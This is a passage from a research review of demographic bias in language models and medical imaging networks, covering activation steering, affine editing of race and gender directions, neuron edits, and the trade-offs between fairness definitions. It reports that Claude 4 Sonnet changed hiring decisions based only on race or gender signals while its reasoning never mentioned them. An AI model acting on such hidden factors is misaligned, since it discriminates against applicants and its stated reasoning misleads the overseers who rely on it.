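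In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) had Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, approve or deny invented mortgage applications. The two applications in each of 1,500 pairs differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.1% of applications with Black-associated names and 27.3% with White-associated names. It reached different decisions in only 22 pairs, with each group favoured in about half of them.

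The activations nevertheless differed by race. The researchers averaged the difference within pairs and added multiples of it to the activations for 32 approved applications with White-associated names. In layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the average difference turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Pushing in the opposite direction had little effect. In Qwen2.5-14B the asymmetry was reversed, and applications with Black-associated names were easier to flip. The test gave no reliable result for Llama-3.1-8B, because steering made the model unlikely to give either of the two permitted answers.

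This is consistent with the equal approval rates because the push was very large. The average difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, so 40 times that difference is about 40% of their size. Changing the name on an application moves the activations by only about one times the difference, which the researchers had already found has no consistent effect. Race could therefore affect the decision under steering, but the matched applications showed that it normally didn't in this task.

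Tripathy and Buckmann also made placebo directions from pairs of names associated with the same race. These flipped far fewer decisions, which suggests that the effect isn't due to names in general. But the placebo directions were much shorter, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push, which could explain part of the difference.

### Hiring decisions

If a model treats groups differently, researchers can remove the attribute and check whether the difference disappears. Karvonen and Marks (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025) did this with models that screened 111 real résumés under names signalling different races and genders. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In simple tests, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture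 or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points.

The differences consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The bias persisted after the researchers removed language about diversity from the company descriptions, which had been one possible cause. The bias was not visible in the models' written reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

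Karvonen and Marks then applied affine editing to four open models, at every layer and every token, using race and gender directions taken from a separate set of invented scenarios. The edit reduced the bias to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. Deleting the directions instead left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Even with affine editing, the smaller Gemma-3 model lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the other three models lost between 0.1 and 1.1.

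This is stronger evidence of reliance than steering provides, because the bias arose without any intervention and mostly disappeared when the researchers neutralised the directions. The edit also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned a college alumni group. Before the edit, models favoured members of groups from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can also signal prestige or location, but neutralising a race direction found without any reference to colleges removed most of the preference.

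Karvonen and Marks cite work by Nguyen and Tan in which erasing race from two smaller models roughly halved the bias but generalised poorly to prompts with a different format.

### Film recommendations from indirect cues

The most detailed study of indirect cues, by Yan and colleagues, used matched conversations that covered the same topics, with or without hints about the user. The hints pointed to one of nine groups, such as Black users, women or children. After every conversation, five models each recommended five films.

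The researchers measured the change in recommendations in two ways. First, they compared the plot descriptions of the films recommended with and without the hints, counting any change in theme. Second, they took the share of the five recommended films that GPT-4o tagged as associated with the group and subtracted the same share for the neutral conversation. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4o's tags 93% of the time for race, 83% for gender and 63% for age.

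Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was White changed no model's recommendations. Depending on the model, hints about four to seven of the nine groups produced a significant change.

To find the layers involved, Yan's team copied the last token's activations from the conversation with hints into the neutral one, one layer at a time. They selected the layers where this brought the model's next-word probabilities closest to those it gave after the hints. In those layers, they calculated

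size of (activations with hints − neutral activations) / size of the activations for the film request alone.

This signal was larger in conversations where the recommendations changed more. For hints that the user was Black, the signal's correlation with the change in tagged films ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. The highest correlation in the study, 0.87, was between the signal for Asian users in Llama-3-8B and the change in plot descriptions. For White users, whose hints had no effect on the recommendations, the correlation with plot descriptions was at most 0.34.

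The correlations are weaker evidence than they may seem. The model computes its first word from the last token's activations, so a larger change there should tend to produce a larger change in the output, whatever caused it. The signal also measures only how much the activations changed, not whether they changed towards a representation of race or age. A mention of Kwanzaa could lead the model to suggest films about Black culture because the subjects are related. Yan and colleagues accept that they can't distinguish this from an inference about the user.

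They then tried removing the signal. They averaged the differences for each attribute to get a direction *v* and applied

*h*′ = *h* − α(*v* · *h*)*v*.

With α = 1, this is ordinary ablation. With α = 5, the highest value tested, it reverses the component and makes it four times as large, which is a form of steering. For comparison, the models were also instructed to ignore demographics.

Each conversation in this test contained hints about two attributes. The table gives the change in the share of films tagged with the attribute the researchers tried to suppress, then the change for the other attribute. A change of −0.130 means 0.65 fewer such films in a list of five.

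| Model | Attribute removed | Other attribute | Exact removal (α = 1) | Most effective α | Instruction to ignore | Other attribute, at most effective α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Race | Age | −0.059 | −0.130 | −0.049 | −0.104 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gender | Age | +0.018 | −0.030 | +0.007 | −0.128 |
| Mistral-7B | Gender | Race | −0.009 | −0.169 | +0.022 | +0.004 |
| Mistral-7B | Gender | Age | −0.005 | −0.039 | +0.053 | −0.003 |
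| Llama-3-8B | Race | Gender | −0.017 | −0.030 | +0.025 | +0.002 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gender | Race | +0.027 | +0.014 | −0.076 | −0.002 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that editing the activations works as well as or better than the instruction. Their measure based on plot descriptions supports this in 16 of 18 comparisons, and on Qwen3-8B the edit's effect was up to 9.2 times as large as the instruction's. But any change in the films raises the score on that measure. The results from the tags are more mixed. On Mistral, the instruction to ignore gender increased the share of gendered films, while the edit reduced it. On Llama, the instruction worked better than the edit in all four tests that targeted gender or age.

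Mistral's largest reduction also depends on reversing the direction, since exact removal lowered the share of gendered films by only 0.009. The result for race in Qwen3-8B, where exact removal had a substantial effect, is therefore the clearest evidence that a model relies on what the direction encodes.

Controls with random directions help test whether any edit would have had the same effect. Removing a random direction had almost no effect, but this was a weak test because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with the activations, so removing it changes them very little. A stricter control made the random change as large as the real one. For race in Qwen3-8B, the random change raised the share of tagged films by 0.009, while exact removal lowered it by 0.060 in the same run. At α = 5, random changes of matching size also altered the films' themes, so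 part of the effect of strong edits comes from general disturbance. Neither control can show whether the direction represents the user's race or the topics associated with it.

Removing one attribute often affected another. The share of films tagged with the targeted attribute fell significantly in seven of 18 tests, and the other attribute stayed unchanged in only three of those seven. In Qwen3-8B, an edit aimed at gender reduced age-related films four times as much as gendered ones.

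One reason may be that the attributes share directions. When a conversation hinted at two attributes, the change in activations was roughly a weighted sum of the changes for each attribute alone, but this sum left 30% to 42% of the change unexplained. The combined effect on recommendations was also 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate effects, perhaps because a list of five films has little room for both.

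The models mostly kept their general ability. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.6 points with exact removal and 2.8 points at α = 5. Yan and colleagues didn't test whether a probe could still detect the attributes afterwards.

### Race and ethnicity neurons

*Tracing the Latent Threads* describes editing individual neurons, rather than a direction, in three open models. The researchers searched the last four layers for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as a probe for race, and kept those associated with relevant words, such as "Asian" or "Caribbean". They found some of these neurons using probes trained on explicit mentions of race, and others using probes trained on indirect cues such as a patient's language.

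The models had to choose a patient's race from a sentence in a clinical note that contained only indirect cues. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen2.5-7B made the same mistake 27 times. Mistral-7B's most common mistake with White patients was to label them as Black, which it did 16 times.

The researchers then set the chosen neurons to negative values 5, 10 or 20 times their normal size. At 5 times, editing the neurons for explicit mentions eliminated the original wrong label in all three models. Qwen now answered all of its misclassified cases correctly, Llama about 80% and Mistral 75%. In the remaining cases, Llama and Mistral gave a different wrong answer or no usable answer. Editing the neurons for indirect cues corrected fewer cases and left some of the original errors, even though in Llama these neurons had been more active than those for explicit mentions.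 At 20 times, Qwen gave no usable answer in 63% of cases.

These neurons are close to the output and promote words such as "Asian", so the success with explicit mentions may come simply from stopping the model from giving that answer. The test covered only cases the model had got wrong, so it couldn't show whether the same edit would also spoil correct answers for Asian patients.

### Names and writing style

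An encoded attribute can also have no effect on the output. *It's How You Ask* describes an experiment with 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles, one with features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and one more direct. The researchers also added an instruction to sign off with a woman's or a man's name.

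The gender of the name had no significant effect on the length, complexity or style of the replies, but the style of the request did. Requests with features associated with women generally received simpler and less formal replies. Imitation explains only part of this, since the complexity of the request accounted for at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply.

This matches the probe results for Llama-3.2-3B, which encoded style much more strongly than the gender of the name. But the tests of the replies appear to have used GPT-4, so they don't show how Llama uses the name. The effect of style also doesn't require a representation of gender, because a model could respond to hesitant wording without associating it with women.

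The researchers tried to locate the effect by replacing Llama's activations for one style with those for the other. The output changed most when they replaced activations in the early layers, including layer 0, where probes for style did no better than chance. Replacing all the activations there also swaps the words of the request, so the test can't isolate the effect of style. Steering along the style direction produced more hesitant writing, but only within a narrow range of strengths, above which the text became incoherent.

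Names may have had no effect only because of the task. A name at the end of an email has little bearing on what the model should write, whereas a model screening résumés has to judge the person named. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, names did change who got an interview, and the size of the effect depended on small details such as the description of the company.

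## Does hiding the attribute make decisions fairer?

Karvonen and Marks made hiring decisions more equal by neutralising race and gender inside the models. The argument for doing this more widely is that if developers remove an attribute from a representation completely, nothing computed from that representation can depend on it. Leaving the attribute out of the input isn't enough, because other inputs reveal it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these "redundant encodings".

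### Stronger encoding and larger gaps

Much of the evidence for hiding the attribute comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, each to detect one of three conditions or to recognise scans with no abnormality. They measured how well a linear probe could predict age, sex, race, or sex and race combined, and how much the rate of underdiagnosis (calling an ill patient healthy) differed between groups. The gap between the youngest and oldest adults reached 30 percentage points.

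Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger gaps between groups, with correlations from 0.59 (collapsed lungs and sex) to 0.82 (healthy scans and age) across the five combinations of task and attribute that the paper reports. The encoding may not have caused the gaps, because a training setting could increase both. But training methods designed to stop networks from using the attribute as a shortcut, including adversarial removal, closed a 20-point gap between age groups in the rate of missed enlarged hearts, with a similar overall AUC.

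These corrections often failed when Yang's team tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections. In five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the new data, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. In one case, a network trained at Stanford wrongly called ill women and ill men healthy about equally often there, but on the Boston scans this error rose by 3.9 points for women and only 0.8 points for men.

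Choosing the network that encoded the least about patients' sensitive attributes led to smaller gaps between groups on new data than choosing the one that was fairest on the Boston data. Adversarial removal did best of the six training methods, and Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ for its advantage over ordinary training. Only 42 results per method could not produce a value that small, so they presumably ran the test on resampled copies of those results, which exaggerates the certainty.

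Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, randomly rotated, stretched, shrank and warped chest X-rays to weaken the encoding without using demographic labels. Differences in error rates shrank by 5% between races, 14% between age groups and 22% between sexes. Weaker encoding may not be the only reason they shrank, because such distortions also make a network less likely to memorise its training images.

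### Three meanings of "fair"

Whether hiding an attribute makes decisions fairer depends on the definition of fairness. Suppose a disease affects 40% of group A and 10% of group B, and a model flags people who may have it.

- Demographic parity means that the model flags the same share of each group.
- Equalised odds means that it flags the same share of the ill people in each group, and the same share of the healthy people.
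- Calibration within groups means that its risk scores are accurate in each group. Of the people in group A to whom it gives a 30% risk, 30% are ill, and the same holds in group B.

A perfect model meets the second and third definitions but not the first, demographic parity, because it flags 40% of group A and 10% of group B. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason. They add that it doesn't ensure fair treatment, since a bank could satisfy it by lending to qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another at equal rates.

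The second and third definitions conflict too. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider a version of equalised odds for risk scores, which requires the average score among ill people to be the same in both groups, and likewise among healthy people. They prove that calibrated scores can meet this condition only if prediction is perfect or the disease is equally common in both groups. Yang's results are consistent with this. Among the networks trained to recognise healthy scans, those with smaller differences in errors between age groups tended to have larger differences in calibration (correlation −0.85).

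### The cost of equal positive rates

A model that flags 25% of each group as ill satisfies demographic parity, but it must make errors if the groups have different rates of illness. If 400 of 1,000 people in group A are ill, the model flags only 250 people and misses at least 150 who are ill. If 100 of 1,000 people in group B are ill, at least 150 of the 250 people it flags are healthy. The error rate is therefore at least 15% in each group, and the two rates add up to at least 30 percentage points.

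Choosing another cut-off doesn't reduce the total. If the model flags a share *q* of each group, its error rate in a group with prevalence π is at least |π − *q*|, because the number of people it flags differs from the number who are ill. The two error rates therefore add up to at least

|0.4 − *q*| + |*q* − 0.1| ≥ 0.3.

Flagging 10% of each group, for instance, could make the model perfect for group B, but it would miss at least 300 of the 400 ill people in group A. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general rule. If *e*₀ and *e*₁ are the two groups' error rates, any model that satisfies demographic parity has

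*e*₀ + *e*₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

The rule holds however the model computes its answers. Overall accuracy can hide the harm, because most of the errors may affect a small group.

### Matching overall and within each outcome

Parikh and colleagues, who make the main case against hiding attributes, distinguish two goals for a representation *z*. With overall matching, *z* has the same distribution in every group:

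*p*(*z* | group) = *p*(*z*).

With within-outcome matching, it has the same distribution among the ill people of every group, and among the healthy people of every group:

*p*(*z* | outcome, group) = *p*(*z* | outcome).

Overall matching implies demographic parity. The model computes its decision from *z* alone, so two people with the same *z* get the same decision. If each value of *z* is equally common in both groups, then each decision is also equally common in both groups. The same argument, applied separately to ill people and to healthy people, shows that within-outcome matching implies equalised odds.

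A useful representation can't meet both goals when prevalence differs. Each group's distribution is a mixture of its ill and healthy members. If both kinds of matching held, subtracting one group's mixture from the other's would give

(π₀ − π₁) × [*p*(*z* | ill) − *p*(*z* | healthy)] = 0.

Either the disease is equally common in both groups, or ill and healthy people have the same representations, which would make diagnosis impossible.

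The size of the conflict depends on how much prevalence differs between the groups. Suppose 40% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, and a model flags 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people in both groups. It then flags 44% of group A and 26% of group B. To close this 18-point gap, the model has to flag ill people or healthy people at different rates in the two groups. If prevalence differed by only 5 points, the gap would be 3 points.

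Neither kind of matching keeps the risk scores calibrated in this example. Overall matching gives both groups the same average score, although 40% of one and 10% of the other are ill. For within-outcome matching, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a person is ill:

odds = π / (1 − π) × *p*(*z* | ill) / *p*(*z* | healthy).

The first factor is six times as large in group A as in group B, while the second is the same in both. If a value of *z* is equally common among ill and healthy people, the true risk for people with that value is 40% in group A and 10% in group B, but the model gives them all the same score.

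Within-outcome matching can also hide medical differences. If ill people in one group tend to have more severe disease, matching makes their representations resemble those of milder cases in the other group. But within-outcome matching still holds when prevalence changes, as long as ill and healthy people within each group look the same as before, whereas overall matching breaks because each group's mix of ill and healthy people changes.

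### What happened in experiments

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of matching on five tables of personal data and two CheXpert tasks. To make prevalence differ more between groups, they removed half the positive cases from the group with the lower rate. On the X-rays, they removed half of the women's positive cases. The table shows some of the results. The calibration gap is the difference between groups in how far average predicted risk is from the actual rate.

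| Dataset | Training | AUC | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| | Overall matching | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| | Within-outcome matching | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Dutch census | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| | Overall matching | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| | Within-outcome matching | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
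| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| | Overall matching | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| | Within-outcome matching | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| | Overall matching | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| | Within-outcome matching | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

On Adult and the Dutch census, overall matching nearly achieved demographic parity but made predictions much less accurate and error rates less equal. Within-outcome matching made error rates more equal with little loss of AUC on four of the five tables. The exception was a table of crime rates, where one subgroup had fewer than 80 rows.

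The X-ray results are weaker evidence against hiding the attribute. Even overall matching roughly halved the equalised-odds gap, and AUC fell by only 0.01. This is consistent with the proofs, which show only that overall matching can't make the gap zero when prevalence differs. The ordinary networks already had gaps, and removing the cause of those gaps could narrow them by more than matching widens them. The removal was also incomplete, since probes could still predict sex with AUCs of 0.62 and 0.64, down from 0.98. However, calibration worsened in both tasks.

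### Underdiagnosis and leaked training data

Askari and Golnari also found that partial removal can help. They used LEACE to erase age, sex and race from chest X-ray embeddings, then retrained small neural networks for diagnosis. With BiomedCLIP's original embeddings, the networks mistakenly labelled ill patients as healthy 16.7 percentage points more often among those under 40 than among those aged 60 to 80. Erasure reduced this gap to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO's embeddings, it reduced the gap from 13.6 to 10.1 points.

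The larger improvement came from BiomedCLIP, where erasure had hidden age better. A neural-network probe could still predict age from the edited embeddings with an AUC of 0.69 for RAD-DINO, but only 0.56 for BiomedCLIP. Two models are too few to establish a pattern.

Not every group benefited. With BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients aged 80 or over had been 2.7 points lower than for those aged 60 to 80, but it became 3.5 points higher. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but this change was within the margin of error, and with RAD-DINO the gap barely changed. All these results are averages over only three training runs.

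In the same study, Askari and Golnari tested whether erasure also protects patients against membership-inference attacks, in which someone tries to find out whether a patient's scan was in a model's training data. They trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of the patients, and compared each scan's scores from classifiers that had trained on it with its scores from those that hadn't. Erasure barely changed the attack's AUC, which went from 0.698 to 0.700 with BiomedCLIP and from 0.907 to 0.913 with RAD-DINO.

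The length of training affected the attack's success much more. With RAD-DINO's original embeddings, the attack's AUC rose from 0.694 after five passes through the data to 0.907 after 30, although the classifiers were equally accurate at diagnosis. The attack worked better on patients with unusual scans, but not on those whose demographics the model encoded more strongly. A likely reason is that the attack exploits what a classifier has memorised about individual scans, while LEACE removes only a few directions that distinguish whole groups.

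### When removal helps

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that removing group information from a model can't be both effective and harmless if its future patients resemble those in its training data. They call removal effective if it deletes group information that ordinary training would have encoded, and harmless if it deletes nothing useful for prediction. In their proof, ordinary training encodes only what helps to predict the label, so deleting any of it must make predictions worse unless the deleted information is no longer associated with the label when the model is used.

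Real networks don't fit that assumption well, because they also encode information that no task required, such as race in the untrained network that Glocker's team probed. Removing this extra information doesn't necessarily harm predictions. Parikh and colleagues similarly recommend that developers limit the encoding to what is needed for accurate and fair prediction, rather than try to eliminate it.

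This helps reconcile their results with Yang's. The proofs concern complete removal of the attribute. Yang's team compared networks that encoded it to different degrees and, when choosing networks for new hospitals, excluded any that had lost much accuracy. The two studies also use different measures of success. Yang's main measure was the gap in underdiagnosis, which can shrink while calibration gets worse.

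In Jones and colleagues' experiments on X-rays, skin photographs and retinal photographs, adversarial removal never clearly improved accuracy for either group when training and test data came from the same source. They then altered one group's training data by corrupting images, dropping cases or changing labels, and tested on unaltered data. Removal helped the affected group mainly when the images were corrupted and the groups were easy to tell apart. When the groups were hard to tell apart, removal made predictions worse for both, perhaps because it also deleted signs of disease.

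Removing the attribute is therefore easiest to justify when it has no bearing on the right answer. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, every group had the same résumés, so equal interview rates required no extra errors. Removal is also promising when a model relies on an association that may not hold in other settings. Sharma's matched test can help tell such shortcuts from overlaps. Removing all trace of a group is a poor choice if a disease is more common in that group and doctors need accurate estimates of risk.

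Developers can also leave the representation unchanged and correct the decisions. Hardt and colleagues show how to achieve equalised odds by setting different cut-offs for each group. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) instead adjusts each group's risk scores as if the disease were equally common in all groups. For example, if 75% of one group and 25% of another are ill in the training data, scores of 75% in the first group and 25% in the second would both become 50%.

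Recalibration was tested on networks that detected collapsed lungs partly from the presence of chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. On scans where the drain pointed to the wrong answer, recalibration raised one network's AUC from 0.23 to 0.73. On scans where it pointed to the right answer, the AUC fell from nearly 1 to 0.73. The representation must already have contained signs of disease besides the drain. However, the test used only 100 images and concerned drains, not demographics. Both kinds of correction require knowing the patient's group at the time of the decision, so a hospital that doesn't record it can't use them.
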